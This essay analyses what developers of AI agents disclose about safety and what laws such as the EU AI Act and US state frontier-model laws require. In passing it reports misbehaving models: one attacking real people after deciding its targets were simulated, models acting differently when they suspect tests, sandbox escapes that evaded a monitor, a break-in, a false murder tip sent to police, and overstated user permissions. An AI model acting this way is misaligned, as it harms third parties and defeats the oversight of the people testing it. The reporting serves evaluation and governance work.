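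A model that thinks it is being tested may behave unusually well, but one that thinks its victims are imaginary may behave worse than it would in real use. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the second possibility after Claude Mythos 5 targeted real people during one of AISI's hacking exercises. In simulated repeats, the model often decided on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

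Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects it is being tested, and reassuring results are a large part of what a pre-release document offers. Suppose a developer runs 500 tests, and the model behaves perfectly in all of them but considers the possibility of a test in 96%. That leaves 20 runs in which it didn't, and 20 clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Even those 20 may not be typical, since a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

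An agent's card has the same problem as a model's card, because the toner agent's builder would also test with staged orders, and an outside auditor who signed a credential would also be vouching for a staged test. Figures for honest mistakes should still be more reliable than figures for deliberate rule-breaking, because suspecting a test doesn't help a model tell apart two cartridges that it would otherwise confuse.

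Records of real use avoid the artificiality of staged tests, but they won't show every kind of misconduct. AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards switched off, escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

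### An experiment to settle the rest

A recent model's answers to plain questions appear to carry over to an agent when the harness passes on the whole question. Refusals of openly harmful requests may carry over too, but so far only for some models, and not under persistent attack. Some resistance to prompt injection also carries over, enough to help a builder choose between two models for a similar job. Attack rates, compliance with company rules and success rates depend too heavily on the harness for anyone to copy them from a system card to an agent's card. How one agent behaves is also a poor guide to how a team of agents will behave.

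Several of the larger changes came from harnesses that didn't show the model the whole task, for example by leaving out the answer options, making the model search for the policy, or giving each coder only one module. This may be a useful warning sign for builders, but the missing information is only a guess at the cause, and it doesn't obviously explain what happened inside DrugAgent.

The existing data can't settle how large the interaction between model and harness is. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) reports 21,730 agent runs on nine benchmarks. The collection has since grown to 29,923 runs, 54 models and 13 harnesses, according to *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026). Many combinations are missing because runs are expensive, so researchers can only partly separate the effect of a model from that of its harness. The leaderboard also mainly records which tasks agents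 complete, but a buyer needs to know about the harm they do along the way.

A better experiment would put each of five models into each of five harnesses and give all 25 agents the same office tasks, with write access to realistic copies of shops, mailboxes and ledgers. Telling a 2% rate of serious errors from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 runs per agent (for a 5% significance level and 80% power), or 28,500 in all. Kapoor and Stroebl spent about $40,000 on their runs, so at the same price per run these would cost about $52,000. Detecting interactions between models and harnesses takes more runs than detecting simple differences, so the total would be higher, but still small for a company that trains models.

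The researchers could then hide one agent's results and try to predict them from its model's results in the other four harnesses and its harness's results with the other four models. If the predictions were usually close, a model card and a harness card would be enough for most buyers, but if they were often wrong, somebody would have to test every combination being sold.

The final step would be to have a few of the same agents handle real orders, with firm spending limits, and compare their error rates with those from the tests. The developer, the builder and the customer would have to cooperate, since each controls a different part of the agent. If an agent made serious errors in 2% of its tests but 6% of its real orders, that would show that even the full set of tests had missed something. The model might have behaved differently when it detected signs of a test, or the tests might have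 left out a shop page.

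## How much do developers disclose by choice, and who uses it?

The office manager can't wait for an experiment like that before choosing an agent. The manager has to rely mostly on what the developer chooses to publish, and few developers publish much about how safely their agents behave.

### The safety record of 30 agents

Staufer and colleagues surveyed 30 agents as they stood on December 31, 2025, and counted only four with their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. That count may be too high, since Claude Code's entry on internal safety tests points to a card for a model. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit only ChatGPT Agent and the Gemini product with a dedicated card. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use isn't listed by name among the 30 products on the AI Agent Index's home page.

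Companies were much readier to publish general policies and certificates than results for the agent itself.

| What the researchers could find | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| At least one compliance standard, such as SOC 2 | 25 |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A company-wide AI safety framework | 15 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Isolation from other systems (sandboxing) | 9 |
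| A default for telling people that the agent is an AI | 9 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 5 |
| An agent-specific system card | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |

Three of the 30 agents, Claude, ChatGPT and Codex, had documented outside testing. The researchers found no information about outside testing for 23 others. The remaining four are probably cases like HubSpot's Breeze, whose penetration test is unpublished.

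Eight of the Index's 45 fields concern safety, which makes 240 safety entries for 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them (56%). In the other categories, only 92 of 1,110 entries (about 8%) were empty. This difference is more informative than the total number of empty entries, because a poor search would probably have missed many product and company details too.

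The 135 empty entries may overstate the lack of safety disclosure because one field records known incidents. The researchers found incidents for eight agents, so up to 22 of the empty entries could mean that nothing had gone wrong. Without that field, at least 113 of the remaining 210 entries (54%) would still be empty.

Disclosure also varies widely between companies. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI had information in one. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents had "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of those came with any safety evaluation of the agent.

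The researchers found no documentation that 21 of the 30 agents identify themselves as AI by default. Companies that sell agent builders generally leave this disclosure to their customers. If the toner agent emails a supplier, the office would have to add a line saying that software wrote the message. Some of the 21 agents may identify themselves by default without their developers having documented it, so the number that don't could be lower.

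The number of empty entries differs between versions of the Index. The University of Cambridge's February 2026 press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198 out of 1,350, while the revised paper and the Index's home page give 227. The ranking of product types also changed. In February, browser agents had the highest share of missing safety information (64%), just ahead of business agents (63%). In the revised paper, business agents are at 66%, browser agents at 60% and chat agents at 44%. As of early December 2026, the home page still shows the 2025 edition, which doesn't cover newer products such as OpenAI's Dots. The researchers accept corrections through an online form.

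The Index has more serious limits than a changing total. Staufer and colleagues used only public sources in English and Mandarin, received few replies from developers and ran no tests of their own, so they can't distinguish a company that never tested its agent from one that tested it and kept the results private. They make this point about the five Chinese agents, only one of which had a published safety framework. The two cases look the same to a buyer comparing products, but a company with private results could publish them immediately, while one that never tested its agent would first have to build and run the tests.

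### Scores for companies that make models

By one prominent measure, developers have become less transparent about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to how customers use the model. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

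Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators, made others stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score put it in the top three. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74% to 30% in a year.

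A company's transparency score for its models is a poor guide to what it publishes about its agents. IBM scored high for its models, but its agent platform, watsonx, is one of four products in the AI Agent Index with no documented way to stop an agent. Claude Code has the fullest safety documentation of any agent, though Anthropic was in the middle group of model developers, which averaged 36.

The two indexes also seem to disagree about companies that sell to businesses. Wan and colleagues found these companies considerably more open than the rest, especially about data, labour and computing, though this finding depends on only four companies. Staufer and colleagues found that business agents had the most gaps in disclosure. One speculative explanation is that business customers ask suppliers about training data because they worry about copyright claims, but ask less about an agent's behaviour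 because the platform makes that partly their own responsibility.

A third set of scores shows how much the choice of questions matters. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) uses software that searches for public documents about a model and has three language models vote on whether each topic is covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. xAI scored among the highest, at about 80%, in the same month that Wan and colleagues ranked it joint last.

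Both results could be right. The Atlas gives 45% of its points to safety tests and critical risks, on which xAI had published a fair amount. Wan and colleagues gave 34 of their 100 indicators to the resources that go into a model, about which most companies say little. They also scored an older model, Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1. The Atlas scores also call for some caution because they depend on what a search service returns and how language models judge it. The paper describes 23 subsections but lists 36 in its scoring table.

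The Atlas is more useful for showing where the gaps in disclosure are. Deceptive behaviour, invented facts and child safety were each worth up to four points per model, or 200 across all 50. The models lost 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on invented facts and 116 on child safety.

Mamirov and colleagues also examined documents for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. Software that compares hundreds of cards may fail to match "How to use" with "Usage", though a buyer can work out that they mean the same thing.

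Disclosure was already uneven before agents. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed nearly 75,000 models that were on Hugging Face in October 2022. About 43% had a model card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Of the 32,111 cards, 74.3% had a section on training, 17.4% had one on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. The 100 most downloaded models did better, but fewer than half of their cards had a section on either limitations or evaluation.

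Calling a document a model card doesn't seem to improve it. Bhat and colleagues checked 132 documents in 2022 and found that those on Hugging Face, which applies the label automatically, contained about as much information as project descriptions on GitHub that never mentioned model cards. Only 32% of all the documents explained when not to use the model, and fewer than 10% described how the developers had handled ethical problems.

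Automation had a clearer but narrow effect. Only 639 of the 32,111 cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building software had generated about 85% of those. This gives some support to proposals to have software fill in agent cards, but it also suggests that cards might end up containing whatever is easiest to collect. For example, software can list the toner agent's tools, but the card might omit how often the agent buys the wrong cartridge because somebody has to find that out.

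### Do better documents change what people do?

Liang and colleagues tried to measure directly how a detailed card affects a model's downloads. In November 2022, a Hugging Face employee on the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had a very short card or none. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the change, and used 92 similar models as a control group.

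Downloads rose by 29% for 16 of the models (95% confidence interval 11% to 48%), while the control group showed no significant change. For the other 26, which had received their cards a week earlier, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% in the control group.

Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger group. This explanation seems doubtful, because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads and would also have reduced downloads in the control group.

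That leaves one positive result and one null result from a small study. The positive result shows only that more people downloaded the models. A card with clear instructions for getting started could attract users who never read about the model's limitations.

The study by Bhat and colleagues offers rare evidence of how carefully experts read model cards. They recruited 16 people who had each shared at least one machine-learning model, and gave them a model card and the code it described. The card contradicted the code in three places. Participants could correct anything, but nobody fixed all three. Together they fixed 19 of a possible 48, or about 40%. They had roughly 20 minutes for each task and no warning about the errors, so a proper audit would presumably find more.

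Eight of the 16 participants used DocML, a tool that displays the standard model card headings beside the code. Three of them wrote something about ethics and none of the other eight did, but in such small groups the difference could easily be due to chance. The tool didn't help them spot mistakes, as they fixed nine and the others fixed ten. This suggests that fixed headings on agent cards may lead developers to cover more topics but won't make the entries accurate.

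### What buyers and experts do with them

The best evidence about buyers comes from local government in the United States. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied the GovAI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions that hundreds of vendors have filled in for public agencies. They scored 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from agencies.

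Vendors explained well what their products were for, but 21 of the 39 forms contained no performance results. In 18 of those, the vendor named a measure such as accuracy without giving a number. When asked about performance, another vendor reported a "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time". An agency might well want to know about this time saving, but it doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

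Vendors and officials often wanted different things from the form. Completed forms go into a searchable registry, and one vendor hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on its entry. Some officials wanted details about training data and bias, while another official had no interest in the technology and asked only, "how does it solve the problem?" Both groups acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret a very detailed answer.

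Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms work poorly as assessments but fairly well as conversation starters. One official got a more candid answer because the vendor trusted the agency and "knew it wasn't a 'gotcha.'" The researchers volunteered in the coalition that runs the form, which may have made them more sympathetic to it, but their conclusion fits their interviews. The office manager could use an agent card the same way, by asking the builder about every vague or empty entry. This works only for a prospective buyer, so a shop that receives a strange order lacks that leverage.

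Expert readers, by contrast, have too much material. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for leading models, totaling about 476,000 words, for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* in the newsletter Free Systems. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading each.

Campsie and colleagues wanted to condense each model's record to the size of a Pokémon card, but found the evidence hard to compare. Developers often run different tests, and even on the same benchmark they may choose different tasks, tools or amounts of reasoning. Scores on several familiar benchmarks are so close to the maximum that small differences mean little. Harder tests would help, but they make it difficult to compare new models with old ones.

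They point to Mowshowitz's book-length reviews as a sign of how much work it takes to interpret these documents. The public may get most of the value of a long system card through such reviews, because a few specialists read the card closely, question the developer's reasoning and report what they find. This works tolerably well for a famous model, but nobody is likely to review a little-known agent in such depth, such as one that buys office supplies.

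*AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that companies should publish information that helps a particular reader make a particular decision. Investors, governments, campaigners and researchers need different things, so a single report can't satisfy all of them. The paper draws on decades of experience with corporate reporting on subjects such as climate change. Partnership on AI, which has drafted disclosure recommendations along these lines, employs Wallace and is a client of Allison-Hope.

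In *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reviewed 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 papers with evidence on how documentation works in practice. They found that no single form of documentation serves every group equally well, and that the people who write it often lack the time, resources and incentives to do it properly.

The principle is easy to apply to the toner agent. The manager needs its error rate and spending limits to decide whether to buy it. The bookkeeper needs to know which ledger entries the agent wrote to decide how many to check. A shop needs to know who will pay if something goes wrong to decide whether to accept an order. None of them needs 30,700 words of documentation. The principle is weak when disclosure is voluntary, because the developer also chooses its audience and will naturally favour customers and investors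 over the shop.

Some organisations have started rewriting documents for their own readers. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (2025) describes how Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, turned model cards into a tool for deciding who may use which model. The cards also show students each model's costs, privacy risks and limits. The school hopes that regular exposure will teach students to evaluate models, but it hasn't yet tested this.

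Testing the usefulness of agent cards directly wouldn't be difficult. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), AI developers read about a system and wrote a short email advising an ethics committee whether to adopt it. Researchers could give office managers a short agent card, a long system card or a sales brochure, and ask them to choose between two agents. One agent would have a serious flaw, disclosed in both the agent card and the system card. The share of managers who avoid the flawed agent would be a better measure of a document's usefulness than its download count.

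### Developers' reasons for saying little

Security is the reason developers give most openly for withholding information, as OpenAI did in its ChatGPT Agent card. It is a good reason to withhold a working attack, but a weak reason to withhold test results. The card reports that the agent scored 67% on resisting attempts to make it fetch private data. An attacker may learn from this score that such an attempt is worthwhile, but would probably try anyway. Customers can learn from it not to connect the agent to sensitive files.

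Trade secrets are a stronger reason for withholding information in some areas than in others. Mamirov and colleagues note that detailed documentation can reveal a company's training methods, data sources and design choices to competitors. This fits Wan and colleagues' finding that companies are especially secretive about training data and computing power. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly all of this information and stay in business, though a company competing to build the most capable model may have more to lose.

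For agents, much of the missing information isn't secret in this sense. Any customer who uses an agent can see when it asks for approval. An outside tester's results could embarrass the developer, but they wouldn't let a competitor copy the product.

Cost is also only a partial reason not to disclose. The cards in the download experiment took about 40 minutes each to write. Testing is more expensive. Running 100 errands like those OpenAI gave Operator would cost less than $200 at the price per run that Kapoor and Stroebl paid, but most of the expense would be staff time to build safe copies of shops and mailboxes and check what went wrong. OpenAI can easily afford this. A small builder with several customers and frequent updates may struggle, which is a better reason to share test environments than to disclose nothing.

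The strongest reason for developers not to disclose errors is that doing so can make a product look worse than its rivals. OpenAI disclosed 13 errors in 100 errands for Operator, while Perplexity published no comparable figure for Comet. A careless buyer might conclude that Comet makes fewer mistakes. Kuehnert and colleagues found that legal risk, competition and uncertainty about how readers will interpret an answer all discourage vendors from disclosing more. One company can't solve this alone, because buyers can compare products fairly only if its competitors publish the same figure.

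The scores for model developers are consistent with this. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but gain little from a very high one.

Developers can also share information privately, with governments or with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which covers 13 organisations, warns that private sharing is increasing while public progress remains uneven. Private sharing addresses the concerns about attackers and competitors fairly well. A bank that buys thousands of licences can probably insist on seeing test results, but the office with the toner agent has much less bargaining power and the shops have none.

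### Would certificates serve buyers better?

Companies that sell agents to businesses often offer certificates and audit reports in place of test results. The two best-known standards are SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. In a SOC 2 report, an independent auditor assesses a company's controls over customers' data, such as limits on who can open it and procedures for changing the company's systems. A Type 2 report covers whether those controls worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments.

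There is a reasonable case for relying on outside audits and certifications. An outsider does the checking, whereas a developer writes its own system card. The auditor can see confidential material without publishing it, which addresses concerns about attackers and trade secrets. Buyers don't need to understand prompt injection to ask whether a supplier has a current report. Kuehnert and colleagues found that public agencies already use certifications this way, as a rough sign that a vendor has sound basic practices.

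According to ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps*, 36% of surveyed organisations said the newer standard, ISO/IEC 42001, influenced how they use AI responsibly. Being influenced by the standard is a much lower bar than being certified to it.

A SOC 2 report on the toner agent's builder would be valuable to the manager. The agent reads office mail and uses a saved payment card, so a break-in at the builder could do more damage than a year of ordering the wrong cartridges. A system card for the model would not cover the builder's passwords, backups or staff access, so the vendors are right that a standard audit serves buyers better on these questions.

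But the manager also wants to know how often the agent buys the wrong cartridge, whether it asks before paying an unfamiliar shop and how often a malicious web page can take control of it. A builder with excellent data security could still have an agent that gets one order in ten wrong. ISO/IEC 42001 is more relevant because it requires organisations to assess the risks of their AI systems. A certificate makes it more likely that somebody has thought about these failures, but it doesn't give the manager the results.

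The AI Agent Index lists a compliance standard for 25 of its 30 agents but internal safety results for only five. Breeze's listed credentials, for example, include SOC 2 and two privacy laws, GDPR and HIPAA, but it has no published test results.

Kuehnert and colleagues point out that no comparable certification covers how a model behaves, whether it is biased or whether it suits a particular use. An auditor could offer one for agents, for example by putting each product through the same 1,000 staged purchases and publishing the number of serious errors. Like the toner agent's card, the certificate would lapse when the model or a tool changed, so it would be more expensive to maintain than a yearly audit of a company's controls. In the meantime, the manager can use SOC 2 to rule out builders with poor security, then ask the rest what happened when they last ran their agent on 100 ordinary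 orders.

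## What the law requires developers and deployers to disclose

If the toner agent's builder won't say how often the agent makes mistakes, the office manager can choose another supplier but usually can't point to a law that requires an answer. People who favour voluntary disclosure expect customer pressure to be enough, while others want governments to require disclosure. Several laws already require some, but most of them apply to models or to products with sensitive uses such as hiring. The main exception is a rule in the European Union's AI Act that applies when an agent interacts with a person.

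### How the AI Act treats agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary".

Duties under the Act depend on an organisation's role. The provider of a system develops it, or has it developed, and supplies it under the provider's own name. The deployer uses it at work. For the toner agent, the builder is the provider, the office is the deployer, and Google is the provider of the underlying model. An office that built its own agent would be both provider and deployer.

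The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed the timetable. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the changes took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before many of the rules for high-risk systems were due to start.

| Starting date | Duty |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Developers document new general-purpose models |
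| August 2, 2026 | Chatbots and agents tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| December 2, 2026 | Generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 mark their output as AI-made |
| August 2, 2027 | Developers document general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Providers document systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring |
| August 2, 2028 | Providers document high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

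### Documents for high-risk systems

The technical documentation in Annex IV of the Act is the closest thing in these laws to a complete agent card. It covers the system's purpose, version, architecture and interactions with other software, as well as human oversight, cybersecurity, known limitations, risk management and changes over the system's lifetime. It also includes signed and dated test reports. A provider that completed it honestly for an agent would have to describe the harness as well as the model.

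But the provider prepares this file for regulators, and a customer has no general right to read it. Under Article 13, the customer gets instructions for use, which must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and how a person can oversee it. They must also explain how to collect and interpret the system's logs. The office manager would find these instructions more useful than the Annex IV file because they are for the people who run the system.

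High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for an agent, since Anthropic took longer than that to discover a break-in by one of its models.

The EU AI Act requires Annex IV technical documentation for high-risk systems, and a system's risk category depends on its purpose. Arthur Cox, a law firm, lists the high-risk areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Buying toner falls outside these areas, so a purchasing agent that can spend $500 a month without approval may have no Annex IV file, while an agent that only ranks job applications needs one.

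Suppose the office also has its toner agent sort job applications. By changing the agent's purpose, the office would become the provider of a high-risk system. The amended Article 25 would then require the builder to give the office enough technical documentation to assess compliance, a description of known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. The builder can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system, and many builders probably will.

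Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with the suppliers of its model, tools and services, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt. When knowledge of a system is divided among companies, these agreements work better than any new form could, because they oblige the suppliers who have the information to share it. The builder of an ordinary office agent would benefit from the same arrangement, but has to negotiate it without legal backing.

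The rules make a large exception for older systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start must comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. Builders replace an agent's model or tools every few months, so an older agent's exemption may depend on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change in design.

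### What model developers owe to builders

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and to give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the contents, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, training process, data, computing power and energy consumption. The developer must also give companies that build the model into their own systems enough information to understand what it can and can't do, and publish a summary of the training data.

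The Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025, collects these items and marks which are for the AI Office, national authorities or builders. Companies that sign the code don't have to publish the completed form, though the code encourages them to consider it. The toner agent's builder could therefore get information from Google that the office manager never sees, but that information wouldn't cover how the model behaves in the builder's own harness.

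Agent capabilities matter more in the EU's rules for the most powerful models. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it counts as posing systemic risk. If it does, the developer must assess and reduce the systemic risks, including those from using the model as an agent. This may make agents safer, but most of the resulting documentation goes to the AI Office rather than to buyers.

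CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has so far enforced these obligations mainly through technical discussions with companies. The Office expects to use its formal powers, available since August 2026, when those discussions aren't enough.

### Telling people that an agent is acting, and for whom

Article 50 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring disclosure when an agent acts. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (July 20, 2026) apply this to agents that make bookings, manage correspondence, negotiate contracts or buy things. Such an agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. A provider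 that can't predict whom the agent will meet should instruct the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely.

When the toner agent emails a supplier in the EU, a line at the top with the office's name and a statement that an AI agent wrote the message would probably be enough. The supplier would then know whom to ask about a strange order, information that a signed web request doesn't include. The builder couldn't meet this duty with an agent card, because the European Commission doesn't consider it sufficient to disclose this only in documentation or terms and conditions. The person has to see the disclosure by the time the interaction begins.

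Notice is not required where the use of AI is obvious. One of the Commission's examples is an internal procurement assistant for trained staff who know they are using AI, which is close to the toner agent. The colleagues who normally ask the agent for supplies may not need a notice, but someone in another department who gets an unexpected question from "Purchasing" probably does.

The disclosure rule helps shops less, because it protects people and the agent often deals with software. The guidelines exclude backend calls between AI systems when the results aren't meant to reach a person. The same probably applies to an online shop that processes an order automatically. But if a shop employee later answers the agent's email about a missing parcel, that employee is entitled to know that they are dealing with an AI.

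The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The instruction to disclose whom the agent represents seems the easiest part to challenge, since Article 50 itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. Violating the article can still bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

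### State laws on frontier models

Members of the US Congress have made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, but Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) reports that none is law. The main US disclosure duties for frontier models come from three states whose laws share much of their wording.

All three laws apply to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The text of California's law, available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must contain seven things:

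- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- general restrictions on its use

In addition to the seven basic items, a large developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It must also publish a framework explaining how it manages these risks. A developer can include the required information in a model card or system card, so the law makes part of an established voluntary document compulsory. But the seven basic items could fit on half a page, and none of them covers tools, permissions or approval steps.

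A company that puts an existing model in a new harness probably doesn't need a new report. The changes that made Claude Code worse wouldn't have required one either. The builder of the toner agent has no obligations under these laws because it didn't train a frontier model.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires almost the same report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming their owners and contacts, and to renew it every two years.

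Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. The requirements for incident reports and filed statements start in January 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for both transparency reports and audits. The engrossed bill, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, sets that date for risk frameworks and audits but gives no separate date for transparency reports.

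| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | 72 hours, on a similar test |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
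| State's first yearly summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits. Under the engrossed bill, the auditor sees unredacted documents and can't have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

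These are good safeguards, but the audit doesn't test how an agent behaves. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the audit's purpose as assessing whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. An auditor might confirm that Google followed its own framework on catastrophic risks without learning whether Gemini ever makes duplicate purchases.

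### Which incidents developers must report

The incident rules depend more on what a model does, so they could cover an agent's actions, but only in extreme cases. A catastrophic risk is one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have contributed by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by escaping its developer's or user's control, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be a serious crime if a person did it. Those crimes include theft by false pretence, so an agent's fraudulent purchases could in principle qualify.

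The toner agent would have to obtain about 11.9 million cartridges by fraud, at $84 each, to reach $1 billion. Obtaining that many through an honest mistake wouldn't count as theft.

A developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk. It must also report theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring even if no harm results, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some conduct described in Anthropic's system cards is closer to this last category than to the others, but overstating a user's permission in order to finish a task probably doesn't raise catastrophic risk enough to require a report.

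The false murder tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police almost certainly falls outside all these categories, since it injured nobody and deceived the police rather than Anthropic. Once Anthropic had found the tip, a 72-hour reporting rule covering such incidents would have made it warn the police about six days sooner, but the rule wouldn't have made the company search its logs any earlier.

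All three laws exempt individual reports from public records requests, and the states will publish only anonymised summaries. This may be justified, because a detailed report could reveal a weakness that others could exploit. But it also means a shop owner won't be able to look up whether a particular agent has caused trouble.

The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. New York's penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The prohibition can apply to a system card's claims about weapons, but not to a claim that an agent always asks before paying, which ordinary laws against misleading advertising might cover.

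### Guidance from Singapore and NIST

Governments have also published guidance specifically for agents, but it is voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit what an agent can access, make named people responsible, require human approval at important points and keep logs. It also recommends telling users what the agent can do, which of their data it can access and whom to contact if it malfunctions. An organisation could copy these items almost directly onto an agent card.

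The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on standards for AI agents in February 2026. That month, its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on how to identify agents, check their authority, and reliably record which agent took an action and who authorised it. The centre was consulting on technical methods and did not recommend a card for buyers. Such standards could make later disclosure laws easier to write, because a legislature could refer to an agreed record format instead of inventing one.

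### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Amazon sued Perplexity in a federal court in California in November 2025 over the Comet browser, whose AI agent shops on Amazon through customers' accounts. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser and entering Amazon's systems without permission. It argued that shopping agents should operate openly and respect a store's decision whether to accept them. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should be able to do what the customer can.

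On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary order against Perplexity, finding that Amazon was likely to succeed because Comet had permission from its users but not from Amazon. A federal appeals court temporarily suspended the order later that month, and neither ruling decided the case.

Amazon relied mainly on laws against unauthorised computer access, since no general US law required Comet to identify itself. If Amazon's argument prevails, websites could in effect require disclosure by refusing access to agents that don't identify themselves. This would give the shops that the toner agent visits more power than Article 50 does. But it would also let a large store exclude agents that compete with its own, even if they identify themselves.

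### Who owes what for the toner agent

Suppose the office is in Dublin, and Google trained Gemini 3.8 Flash with enough computing power for the state laws to apply.

| Information | Who owes it | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can and can't do | Google | The builder |
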